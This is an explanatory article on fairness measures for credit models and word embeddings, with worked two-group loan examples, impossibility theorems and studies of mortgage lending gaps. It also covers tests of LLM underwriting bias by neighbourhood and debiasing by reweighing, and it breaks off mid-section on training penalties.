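# Algorithmic bias in lending and word embeddings, and how fairness is certified

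## Credit models, word embeddings and measures of fairness

Algorithmic bias occurs when a computer system systematically treats or portrays groups of people differently in a way that observers judge unfair. The groups usually differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age that the law or a fairness rule forbids as a basis for unequal treatment. Much of the research concerns credit models and word embeddings. Credit models estimate how likely an applicant is to repay, and lenders use the estimate to decide whether to approve a loan and how to price it. Word embeddings represent words as lists of numbers that software can compute with, and they pick up stereotypes from the text that people write.

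To detect or reduce bias, researchers first have to define a measure of it. They have proposed many measures, several of which conflict mathematically. Some researchers also prove limits on how unfair a given model can be. Such a proven limit is called a fairness certificate, and its usefulness depends a good deal on which measure it limits and what it assumes.

### From an application to a decision

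A credit model takes in what the lender knows about an applicant, such as income, existing debts and missed payments. Training on past loans with known outcomes sets the weight of each item. Logistic regression, a simple and common type of model, multiplies each item by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, which is an estimate of the probability of repayment. Commercial scores such as FICO use a points scale instead, but a higher score still means a safer borrower.

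The lender then picks a threshold based on its costs and approves everyone who scores above it. If a default costs the lender *k* times as much as turning away a good borrower, the lender does best to approve applicants whose probability of repaying is at least *k*/(*k* + 1) (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020, *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*). With *k* = 10, the cutoff is 10/11, or about 0.91. A lender that loses less on each default will set a lower cutoff, so two lenders can buy the same score and still have different gaps between groups.

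Leaving race or sex off the application form does not solve the problem. Hardt, Price and Srebro reject that approach in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) because other inputs can reveal the missing attribute. A permitted input that does this is called a proxy. A neighbourhood, for instance, may carry a lot of information about race.

### Word embeddings and harm by stereotype

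A word embedding is a vector, typically of a few hundred numbers, that represents one word. An algorithm learns the numbers from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so words with similar uses get vectors that point in similar directions. The vector for "doctor" is close to the vector for "nurse" and far from the vector for "gravel". The useful information is in the distances and directions between words, since the individual numbers mean little by themselves. Programs for search, translation or document sorting can take the vectors as input.

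The way people use words reflects their attitudes, and those attitudes affect the distances between words in an embedding. In one well-known result, names associated with African Americans were closer to unpleasant words than names associated with European Americans were. This association does not itself deny anyone a loan, so researchers distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly denies people a resource or an opportunity, and *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) places it mostly in employment, finance and housing. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group, stereotypes it or fails to recognise that it exists, which affects what people believe about the group and its standing in society.

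Allocational harm and stereotyping are easy to confuse. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software. Thirty gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite a later harm, such as a biased résumé filter, without measuring it. Blodgett and colleagues argue that stereotyping is bad enough to study in its own right. Separating the two is also practical, because the standard fairness measures compare decisions, often with outcomes as well, and an embedding makes no decisions and so has no approval rates to compare.

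### The measures, on one example

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups, A and B. The base rate is the share of a group with the outcome the model predicts, which here is repayment. It is 80% in group A and 60% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 72 | 48 |
| Approved, would default | 8 | 8 |
| Refused, would repay | 8 | 12 |
| Refused, would default | 12 | 32 |

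Write $Y=1$ for an applicant who would repay, $\hat{Y}=1$ for an approval, and $G$ for the group. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

The lender approves 80% of group A and 56% of group B, so it fails. The adverse impact ratio expresses the same gap as one group's approval rate divided by that of the most favoured group, here 0.56/0.80 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, which *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) traces to US employment-discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. It does not by itself establish disparate impact in the legal sense, which is a neutral practice that burdens one group more without sufficient justification.

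Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. A lender could choose borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and still pass if the approval rates matched. And in the example, a lender with perfect foresight would fail, because it would approve only the 80 people in one group and the 60 in the other who repay, and the resulting ratio of 0.75 is below four-fifths.

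Their alternative, equal opportunity, looks only at people who would repay:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$

This is the true-positive rate, and it is 72/80 = 90% in group A and 48/60 = 80% in group B. Put the other way round, a good borrower in group B is twice as likely to hear no. Equalized odds adds a second requirement, that the false-positive rate match as well:

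$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G=A) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G=B)$$

Here, 8/20 = 40% of would-be defaulters in group A get loans, compared with 8/40 = 20% in the other group. It isn't obvious that getting loans more often benefits group A's defaulters. A real lender can't fill in the bottom half of the table, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Calibration concerns the score $S$ and requires that it mean what it appears to mean in every group:

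$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=g) = s \quad \text{for every score } s \text{ and group } g$$

If a model is calibrated, 60 of every 100 people with a score of 0.6 should turn out positive (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, *On Fairness and Calibration*, 2017). *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) found that training a model for accuracy alone tends to produce something close to calibration by group.

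A closely related measure is the repayment rate among approved applicants, which is 72/80 = 90% in group A and 48/56 = 86% in group B. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) calls equality on this measure predictive parity and warns that a calibrated score can fail it. Suppose all the numbers are ten times larger and the cutoff is 0.8. The 800 approved people in group A all score 0.9, while in group B 320 score 0.9 and 240 score 0.8. If every score is accurate, 720 people repay in group A and 288 + 192 = 480 in group B, which matches the rates in the table. The repayment rates differ even though the scores are accurate, because group B's approved applicants are closer to the cutoff on average.

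All of these are averages over groups. Individual fairness, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) set out in *Fairness Through Awareness*, instead compares people in pairs. It needs a distance $d(x,y)$ that states how different two applicants are for the purpose at hand, and it requires

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y)$$

where $M(x)$ is the set of probabilities with which applicant $x$ receives each possible decision and $D$ measures how far apart two such sets are. For a yes-or-no loan, $D$ can simply be the difference in approval probability. Two applicants at distance 0.05 may then differ by at most five percentage points in their chance of a loan. An ordinary cutoff breaks this rule, since someone just above it has a 100% chance and someone just below it has none, and Dwork and colleagues accordingly allow decisions with an element of chance. The hard part is the distance. They suggest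 that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and they concede that finding a good one is among the most challenging parts of the scheme.

### Why the measures conflict

The conflict became widely known in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It found that Black defendants who did not reoffend had been labelled high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Defenders of the score replied that it was calibrated. Two groups of researchers soon showed why both claims were correct.

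Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions: calibration within each group, an equal average score in both groups among people with the outcome, and an equal average score in both groups among people without it. They proved that a score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The core of the proof fits the loan example. If the scores are calibrated, they must add up to 80 across group A, because 80 people repay, and to 60 across group B. Let $x$ be the average score of defaulters and $y$ that of repayers, the same in both groups. Then

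$$20x + 80y = 80 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 40x + 60y = 60$$

and the only solution is $x=0$, $y=1$. Every defaulter scores 0 and every repayer scores 1, which is perfect prediction. Near misses don't help much either. The theorem has an approximate version, in which nearly meeting the three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. It applies however the scores come about, so a human loan officer is under the same constraint.

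Chouldechova proved the parallel result for yes-or-no decisions from an identity that links the base rate $p$, the true-positive rate (TPR), the false-positive rate (FPR) and the share of approved applicants who repay (PPV, for positive predictive value):

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \text{TPR}$$

If the base rate $p$ differs between groups and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the same, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both match unless the decisions are free of error. In her COMPAS data, the base rate of reoffending was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. In the loan example, one can hold group A's values fixed and try to make group B's match them.

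| Approved (repay + default) | Approval rate | TPR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: 72 + 8 | 80% | 90% | 40% | 90% |
| Group B now: 48 + 8 | 56% | 80% | 20% | 86% |
| Group B, matching TPR and PPV: 54 + 6 | 60% | 90% | 15% | 90% |
| Group B, matching both error rates: 54 + 16 | 70% | 90% | 40% | 77% |
| Group B, matching approvals, best case: 60 + 20 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 75% |

No row for group B can match group A's in every column. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) explains that demographic parity and equalized odds also conflict. When the two groups have the same error rates, the gap in their approval rates equals the gap in their base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR), which here is 0.2 × 0.5, or ten percentage points. The approval gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or the lender approves defaulters at the same rate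 as repayers.

The result only rules out having both properties in a single output, though, and a lender has two outputs, a score and a decision. Reich and Vijaykumar showed that a calibrated score can sometimes lead to decisions with equal error rates at one common cutoff. This requires that, in each group, approved applicants would repay at a rate no lower than the cutoff and refused applicants at a rate below it. The equal-error row of the table meets this condition at a cutoff of 0.75, if the lender has data good enough to sort group B that well, but not at 0.8, because only 77% of approved applicants would repay. In a simulation on US household survey data, they required calibration and equal true-positive rates, which is a weaker condition than calibration and equal error rates. This changed the true-positive rates from 79.5% for more educated applicants and 66.1% for less educated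 ones to 72.7% for both, and increased the lender's loss by about 3%.

Another option is to give up one of the error conditions. Pleiss and colleagues found that calibration is compatible with equality between groups on a single measure of error, but that the best way to achieve both is to discard information about randomly chosen members of the better-served group. They consider this unsatisfactory, and it would be hard to explain to the applicants.

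The theorems also assume that behaviour is fixed. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) assume instead that people respond to the consequences of a decision. An institution can then adjust those consequences until the base rates are equal and the conflict between fairness criteria disappears, but the same decision may have different consequences for different groups. In lending, that could mean different loan terms by race or sex, and deciding on the basis of a protected attribute is disparate treatment.

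In most cases, then, someone has to choose between measures of fairness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) bases the choice on the use: equal false-positive rates for detention, where a false positive locks up someone who would not have offended, and calibration for a medical score that a physician compares with a single threshold. In lending, equal opportunity is appealing because it concerns good borrowers whom the lender turns away. However, it does not address differences in base rates that result from past discrimination.

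### Auditing, debiasing and certifying

An audit measures a model's behaviour on a chosen set of cases. For an embedding, it might measure how close certain names lie to unpleasant words. The percentages for the two-group lender are also an audit, and they have the usual weakness of describing only the cases examined. If those 200 people are a sample of a larger pool, the ten-point gap in true-positive rates, based on 80 repayers in one group and 60 in the other, has a standard 95% interval of about −2 to 22 points. The 24-point gap in approval rates is far too large to be chance.

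Debiasing reduces a measured bias by changing the training data, the vectors, the training procedure or the final decisions. The lender might lower its cutoff for group B, or an engineer might shift the vectors for occupations so that they no longer lean towards one sex. Other measures may get worse as a result. If the lender goes from approving 48 repayers and 8 defaulters in group B to approving 54 and 16, the gap in error rates closes, but the gap in repayment among approved borrowers widens from 4 points to 13. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* criticizes studies that report only one metric because they can hide the trade-off a practitioner most needs to see.

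A certificate is a proof. It might show that the approval gap is below five points, with 95% confidence, for applicants drawn from the same population as the test data. Or it might show that changing only an applicant's recorded sex can never move the score by more than 0.01. Such claims cover cases that nobody has examined, which an audit alone can't do, but they hold only under their assumptions and only for the stated measure. A certificate can also be valid but weak, such as one showing that the approval gap for the lender in the example is at most 30 points.

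Certifying more criteria does not remove that limit. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) treats a fairness criterion as a comparison of some average between two groups. It proves that if the groups' data differ at all, a model can satisfy any finite list of criteria while violating another. For example, two groups might have the same average income but a different spread. The result holds even when base rates are equal. Adding well-chosen criteria shrinks the worst remaining violation but does not bring it to zero. The theorem counts every statistical difference between groups as a violation of some criterion, though many of those differences would not concern anyone. It is therefore a good reason to distrust a certificate of "fairness" with no stated measure, but a much weaker reason to distrust a bound on a specific measure, such as the gap in approval rates among people who would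 repay.

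## How lending decisions come to differ between groups

In the two-group example, 20 points of the 24-point gap in approval rates reflect a difference in repayment, and the other four come from the lender's mistakes. A real lender lacks the data to split its gap this way. The split also does not explain why the groups repay at different rates, and discrimination in jobs or housing may be part of the reason. The French financial supervisor ACPR (2026) therefore separates disparity, bias and discrimination. A disparity is a measurable difference, and calling it discrimination requires a judgement about norms and context.

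In 2023, US lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants for standard home-purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants, according to federal figures cited in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). The figures come from records that lenders must file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). *The role of race in mortgage application denials* uses a more detailed version of these records to compare similar applicants, and the gaps shrink to 2.9 percentage points for Black applicants, 2.2 for Asian applicants and 1.5 for Latinx applicants. These gaps are still large, given that lenders refused only 3.8% of all applications in the sample. They could come from unequal treatment or from something about the applicants that the lenders knew and the researchers did not.

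### Lenders learn only about the loans they make

The example lender has repayment records only for the people its old test approved, 80 in group A and 56 in group B, and it trains its next model on those records. If the old test excluded everyone without a credit card, the new model cannot learn from the records that some people without one are good borrowers.

The resulting error can go in either direction. A lender that used to be stricter with group B will have approved only its safest members, and a model trained on them may underestimate the risk of lending to the rest. A lender that overestimates a group's risk and stops lending to it also stops collecting the repayment data that would correct the estimate.

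Credit analysts call filling in the missing outcomes "reject inference". A common shortcut is to drop the refused applicants, which tests a score only on people who resemble past borrowers. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, tried two better methods on US mortgage applications. They linked 2009–2017 credit reports for 50 million people to property records, marketing data and information about lenders.

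Their first method uses applicants' other debts. Most people who don't get a mortgage still have a credit card or a car loan, so Blattner and Nelson counted an applicant as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on such a debt in the two years after applying. Among approved applicants, for whom both outcomes are visible, this measure was highly correlated with mortgage default.

The second method measures how often marginal borrowers, those who only just got a loan, default. US regulators examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks lend more freely in the months before an examination. If a bank makes ten extra loans in that period and has three extra defaults, the default rate among marginal borrowers is 30%. The examinations follow a fixed schedule, so the extra loans should not reflect a change in local demand or risk. Blattner and Nelson found that marginal minority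 borrowers defaulted 6.9% of the time and marginal non-minority borrowers 6.3%.

Comparing default rates also tests for discrimination. A lender prejudiced against minority applicants would hold them to a stricter standard, so those who were only just approved would default less often than their non-minority counterparts. The minority borrowers did not default less often. But the test covers refinancing loans in lower-income areas, and it can only detect a stricter standard at approval. It would miss discrimination that discouraged people from applying, raised their interest rates or damaged their credit records years earlier.

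### Thin files make scores noisier

Even with complete data on repayment, a score may predict better for one group than for another. A common measure of how well a score predicts is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. For VantageScore 3.0, a widely used US credit score, Blattner and Nelson found that the AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

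One possible explanation for the gap is the model itself, since US law does not allow it to use race and minority applicants make up a small share of its training data. To test this, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using logistic regression and two machine-learning methods with up to 219 items from each credit report. Fitting a separate model to each group did not change the gap much, nor did giving the groups equal weight in a separate test.

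The data mattered more, with differences in the contents of credit files accounting for 46% to 53% of the gap in accuracy between groups. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts on file, and the AUC for people with so few accounts was 0.72, compared with 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. A past default also makes a file less informative, and severe ones were about twice as common among minority applicants.

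The other half is harder to explain. It is concentrated among people who have never defaulted, which suggests that a first default is harder to predict in some groups. Blattner and Nelson tested whether the cause might be missed payments that lenders do not report to the main credit bureaus. They added records of payday loans, which often go unreported, and the gap did not shrink. They found some evidence for another possible cause, that minority and low-income workers have less stable incomes. If so, better records would not remove all of the noise.

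Noise leads to refusals because a sensible lender puts less weight on a score it trusts less. Suppose true creditworthiness has an average of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\tau$ within a group, and the score $s$ equals the truth plus random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If both follow a normal distribution, the lender's best estimate for an applicant is

$$\hat{\theta} = w s + (1-w)\mu, \qquad w = \frac{1/\sigma^2}{1/\sigma^2 + 1/\tau^2}$$

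Suppose two groups have the same distribution of true creditworthiness, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and a lender approves anyone whose estimated creditworthiness is at least 70. The noise in applicants' scores has a standard deviation of 5 in the first group and 11 in the second. An applicant who scores 80 gets an estimate of 76 in the first group and 69 in the second, so the lender approves one and refuses the other. About 16% of people in each group truly deserve a loan, but the lender approves 13% of the first group and 7% of the second.

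The noisier group has the lower approval rate here because the cutoff is above the average. If the cutoff were below the average, noise would raise weak applicants' estimates, and the noisier group would have the higher approval rate.

Blattner and Nelson estimated that the noise in credit scores for US mortgage applicants had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and over 50% of others. In a simulation, Blattner and Nelson made the scores equally precise for both groups and left everything else unchanged, including the difference in underlying default risk. The approval rate for minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half the gap. For low-income applicants it rose by only 0.8 percentage points, partly because the more precise scores also identified risky applicants whom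 lenders had been approving by mistake.

These figures depend on a fairly simplified model that assumes normal distributions, perfect competition between lenders and no differences in interest rates. Blattner and Nelson also had to infer race and ethnicity from names and addresses. The evidence that scores are less accurate for minority applicants is stronger than the estimate of how many loans they lose as a result.

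Thin files can also perpetuate themselves, because people who can't get credit don't build up a credit history, so their next score is noisy too. Some refused applicants would also have to change more than others to be approved. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, measure this as the least effort an applicant would need to get approved through feasible changes. If one person needs $200 more income and an otherwise comparable person needs $400 more, the second is less likely to reapply successfully. In their mortgage data, refused women would have needed more effort than refused men, even when the model met standard measures of fairness.

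### Permitted inputs that act as proxies

Savings help people repay loans, but suppose a lender has no data on savings. If people in one neighbourhood have less saved on average, a model that uses neighbourhood as an input will give lower scores to everyone who lives there, including those with large savings. Neighbourhood is useful to the lender because it correlates with savings, but it also correlates with race. Removing it may only shift the weight to the next best substitute.

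How much proxies for race or ethnicity matter depends on the data a lender uses. Blattner and Nelson cite earlier research which found that the inputs to typical US credit scores are not such proxies. Their own machine-learning models predicted minority membership better than logistic regression did, but their accuracy was no more or less even across groups. Proxies may be more of a problem for lenders that use data beyond credit reports.

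Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, studied 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within twelve months. A logistic regression without sensitive attributes still produced an adverse impact ratio of 0.67 for a disadvantaged group defined by both ethnicity and economic position. Among people who would repay, that group's approval rate was 16.5 points lower. A neural network was more accurate (an AUC of 0.792, compared with 0.734), but its adverse impact ratio was only 0.58. Both ratios are well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, although Alcarva could raise them above 0.8 with a small loss of accuracy.

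The ratios alone don't establish that proxies account for the whole gap. A lower repayment rate in the disadvantaged group would reduce its approval rate even if no input acted as a proxy, and so could noisier data. Because the group's definition mixes ethnicity with economic position, the figures also can't show how much of the gap is related to ethnicity. They do show that leaving out the sensitive attributes was not enough to produce similar approval rates.

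### More flexible models

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, suggest two reasons why a more accurate model could widen the gap between groups. A flexible model can find relationships between permitted inputs and default that a simple model misses, and these may happen to favour one group. It can also combine permitted inputs to infer the excluded attribute, which they call triangulation.

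The first can happen without any inference about race. Suppose a simple model predicts a 10% default risk for everyone in two groups of 100 people. A more flexible model accounts for the fact that people with steady incomes default 6% of the time and people with irregular incomes 16% of the time, whatever their group. If 70 people in group A and 50 in group B have steady incomes, the average predicted risk falls to 9% in group A and rises to 11% in group B. Every prediction is more accurate, but group B is worse off on average. With triangulation, by contrast, irregular income would raise a person's predicted risk mainly because it was more common in group B.

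Fuster and colleagues predicted default on US mortgages with both traditional and machine-learning models. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning, which the researchers attributed mainly to the greater flexibility of the machine-learning models. They then simulated a market in which lenders used the predictions to set terms. Machine learning made interest rates more unequal between groups, but according to their summary on VoxEU, an economics website, it also helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages.

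The finding on approvals isn't directly comparable with Alcarva's, although the two appear to conflict because Alcarva's neural network had the lower approval ratio. Fuster and colleagues asked whether more people in a disadvantaged group would get loans under the new technology. Alcarva's ratio compares approvals in that group with approvals in the most favoured one, so it can fall even if both groups gain. The data also come from different countries and types of lending.

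Fuster and colleagues' findings are consistent with those of Blattner and Nelson, who found that better models did little to close the gap in accuracy. A new model can be equally helpful for ranking borrowers within each group and still raise one group's average predicted risk. Fuster and colleagues can't determine whether the relationships the flexible model finds are themselves a product of discrimination. If members of one group have irregular incomes because employers treat them worse, the model's prediction is accurate but passes on the disadvantage. The study also simulates the market, so it can't show what lenders did when they adopted the technology.

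### The price of a loan

Approval rates don't show differences in what approved borrowers pay. Those differences are hard to interpret because a lender may charge more for a riskier loan. In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by studying loans guaranteed against default by the government-sponsored mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac or by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). A guarantee removes much of the lender's reason to charge for the borrower's credit risk, so a difference in rates between equally risky borrowers needs some other explanation.

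"Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era" found that Black and Latinx mortgage borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than other borrowers of equivalent risk, especially in neighbourhoods with a high minority share. It estimated that this cost them over $450 million a year. Online "fintech" lenders, which rely more on algorithms, had similar rate gaps to other lenders on loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. Their gaps were smaller on FHA loans issued in 2009–2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018–2019. A 2019 draft reported that fintech lenders discriminated about 40% less. People still quote that figure, but the published version replaced it with these more mixed results.

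The guarantee helps to rule out credit risk as an explanation for the difference, but it does not show what the actual cause is. Lenders might charge more where they face less competition, or to people who are less likely to compare offers, without considering race. Under the legal rule that Bartlett and colleagues apply, these reasons would not excuse the difference, because neither is related to creditworthiness.

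A more serious objection is that the interest rate is only part of the price. US borrowers can pay an upfront fee, known as discount points, to get a lower rate. On a $300,000 mortgage, one point costs $3,000. A borrower short of cash may accept a higher rate instead. Bhutta and Hizmo (2020), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, had data on rates, points and fees together. They too found gaps in interest rates by race and ethnicity, but differences in points offset them, and total fees did not differ. Minority and white borrowers faced the same trade-offs between points and rates but tended to choose differently.

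If that holds generally, lenders offer everyone the same deals, and much of what looks like unequal pricing comes from differences in cash or preferences. But National Mortgage News' *FDIC study finds minorities pay thousands more to refinance* describes research at the US deposit insurer that found Black and Hispanic borrowers paid about 0.06 percentage points more in interest on conventional purchase loans, or $180 a year on a $300,000 balance. They also paid more, not less, in points, and more in total loan costs, although they received larger credits from lenders. So it's unclear whether unequal pricing is widespread, and measuring it requires data on all the parts of the price.

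### Language models as underwriters

A credit model has a fixed list of inputs and a weight or rule for each. A large language model (LLM) reads an application as text and writes an answer, and it carries associations learned from its training text. In 2024, 38% of US mortgage lenders used some form of AI, and 63% of those relied on outside products for tasks such as sorting documents, underwriting and scoring risk. Agarwal and colleagues take these figures from an industry survey. The figures cover AI of all kinds, so they don't measure how many lenders let a language model influence a decision.

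Early tests explicitly stated the applicant's race to the model. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen and colleagues (2024) made 6,000 applications from 1,000 real HMDA records by varying race and credit score, then gave them to GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time. According to Agarwal and colleagues, its recommendations differed by race. Cook and Kazinnik (2025) ran a similar test with simulated applicants and found differences larger than those in historical lending. But a real application would not normally give an underwriter the applicant's race as a factor to consider, and both models and developers may treat an explicit mention as a special case.

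Agarwal and colleagues varied the neighbourhood instead. They took real home-purchase applications from 2023 that lenders had refused, all from census tracts (small areas the US government uses for statistics) with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. For each application, they looked for a tract in the same metropolitan area that was at least 70% white and had a similar income level, which produced 8,373 pairs. Both versions of an application had the same applicant income, loan amount, debts and loan-to-value ratio, and differed only in the tract's relative income and minority share.

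They gave both versions to four models with downloadable weights: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra training on financial text. Each model had to approve or deny the loan and, for a denial, choose from the nine standard reasons that lenders report. Across four prompts, the models made 267,936 decisions.

With no instruction about bias, Llama-3.1-8B refused the minority-tract version significantly more often in all 15 combinations of state and group. The largest gap was for Hispanic tracts in New York, where it refused 54.7% of the minority-tract versions and 34.0% of the white-tract versions. The finance model had significant gaps in 13 combinations and Qwen in 11. Mistral had only two, both small. Real lenders had refused every one of these applicants, so the refusal rates mean little on their own. However, the difference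 within a pair can only come from the neighbourhood fields.

#### Differences in the reasons

Mistral looks almost fair on this evidence, but its reasons for refusal differed by tract. Agarwal and colleagues compared the pairs in which a model refused both versions. For Hispanic tracts in New York, Mistral gave an average of 3.47 reasons for refusing the minority-tract version and 2.56 for the white-tract version. It cited "Other", which gives an applicant little to act on, in 51.3% of the minority-tract refusals and 7.7% of the white-tract ones.

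Popoola and Sheppard (2026) describe the same problem in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, using two hypothetical loan applicants who get the same decision for different reasons. Comparing approval rates would not reveal the difference in reasons.

Some of the reasons had no basis in the application. The prompt contained no credit history, but the finance model cited credit history in 52.6% of refusals for Black tracts in Georgia and 45.9% of those for the matched white tracts. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral more often for minority tracts in 13 of the 15 combinations, although the loan-to-value ratio was the same in both versions.

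Agarwal and colleagues compared the models' reasons with those the original lenders had given, which bears on whether the models were copying real lenders' habits. They used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of reasons on both lists by the number on at least one, so identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. The averages were between 0.21 and 0.40, and for three of the models they tended to be slightly lower for the minority-tract version. The lender had seen that version, so the extra reasons mostly weren't the lender's. But the differences were only 0.008 to 0.023, and the overall match was so poor that this is weak evidence about where the reasons come from.

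#### Telling the models to be fair

In each of the other three prompts, Agarwal and colleagues gave the model one added instruction: to comply with fair-lending law, to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics and other characteristics, or to act as a fair-lending examiner. The table gives the average gap in refusal rates between the two versions, in percentage points.

| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
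|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Comply with the law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as an examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The instruction to ignore the neighbourhood worked best overall and more than halved the largest gap. But with no instruction, Llama-3.1-8B had cited credit history about equally often for both versions. As a side effect of this instruction, it cited credit history more often for minority tracts in 10 of the 15 combinations.

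The instruction to comply with the law made Qwen vaguer. For Black tracts in Illinois, it gave an average of 4.39 reasons for the minority-tract version and 5.21 for the other, but cited "Other" in 68.1% of refusals against 41.7%. Across the 60 combinations of model, state and group for all four models, "Other" was significantly more common for minority tracts in 20 with no instruction, 35 with the instruction to comply with the law, 29 with the examiner role and 15 with the instruction to ignore the neighbourhood. The wording seems to matter a great deal, and a lender could not safely assume that a fairness instruction had helped without testing it.

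#### How far the results carry over

The prompts state the tract's minority share as a percentage. This is much closer to naming a protected attribute than an ordinary proxy such as an address, and a lender has little reason to include it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models respond to a neighbourhood's racial makeup when it is stated, but weaker evidence of how much they would infer from a street name or postcode.

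Some of the gap may also be a reaction to tract income rather than race, because the prompt includes tract income and Agarwal and colleagues matched it only to within 10%. The matching failed for many applications, including about 53% of the eligible ones from Hispanic tracts in Texas.

The prompts also left out credit scores, savings and employment history, which a real underwriter would have. Without this information, the models may have given more weight to the neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues put every prompt into one fixed chat format instead of the format each model was trained on. This can change how closely a model follows its instructions, so the results for the fairness prompts are less certain than the rest.

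All four models are small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and none is close to the current frontier. Agarwal and colleagues did not test the larger commercial systems that lenders are more likely to use. The four models differ so much from one another, despite their similar size, that a lender would have to test its own system with its own prompts, and examine both the decisions and the reasons the system gives.

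## Changing a credit model to narrow the gap

A lender that wants to narrow a gap between groups can change the training data, the training procedure or the decisions it makes with the finished score. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the choice often depends on what the lender controls. A lender that buys its score from another company can't retrain the model, but it can choose its own cutoffs.

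All three approaches require applicants' protected attributes at some stage. Changing the data or the training requires these attributes only while the lender builds the model. Setting a separate cutoff for each group means using them in every decision, which may count as disparate treatment in lending.

### Reweighing the training data

Reweighing makes some past loans count for more in training than others. Each combination of group $g$ and outcome $y$ gets the weight

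$$W(g,y) = \frac{\Pr(G=g)\,\Pr(Y=y)}{\Pr(G=g,\,Y=y)}$$

The numerator is the share of the data that the combination would have if repayment were unrelated to group, and the denominator is its actual share. Suppose the lender in the two-group example knew the outcome for all 200 applicants. Group B is half of them and 70% of all applicants repay, so the expected share of group B repayers is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Their actual share is 60/200 = 0.30, so their weight is 0.35/0.30, or about 1.17.

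| | Applicants | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repay | 80 | 0.875 | 70 |
| Group A, default | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Group B, repay | 60 | 1.17 | 70 |
| Group B, default | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |

In the weighted data both groups repay 70% of the time, so an input that only reveals the group no longer helps the model predict repayment. Income still helps, so if incomes differ between the groups, some of the approval gap will remain. The weights also misstate the risk, because Group B's real repayment rate is still 60%, and the new scores may therefore not be calibrated.

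### Adding a penalty or an adversary during training

Training normally minimises a loss $L$, which measures prediction error. A fairness penalty adds a second term, so that the model minimises $L + \eta\,PI$. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, describe a version called the prejudice remover, in which $PI$ measures how much the decision reveals about the group:

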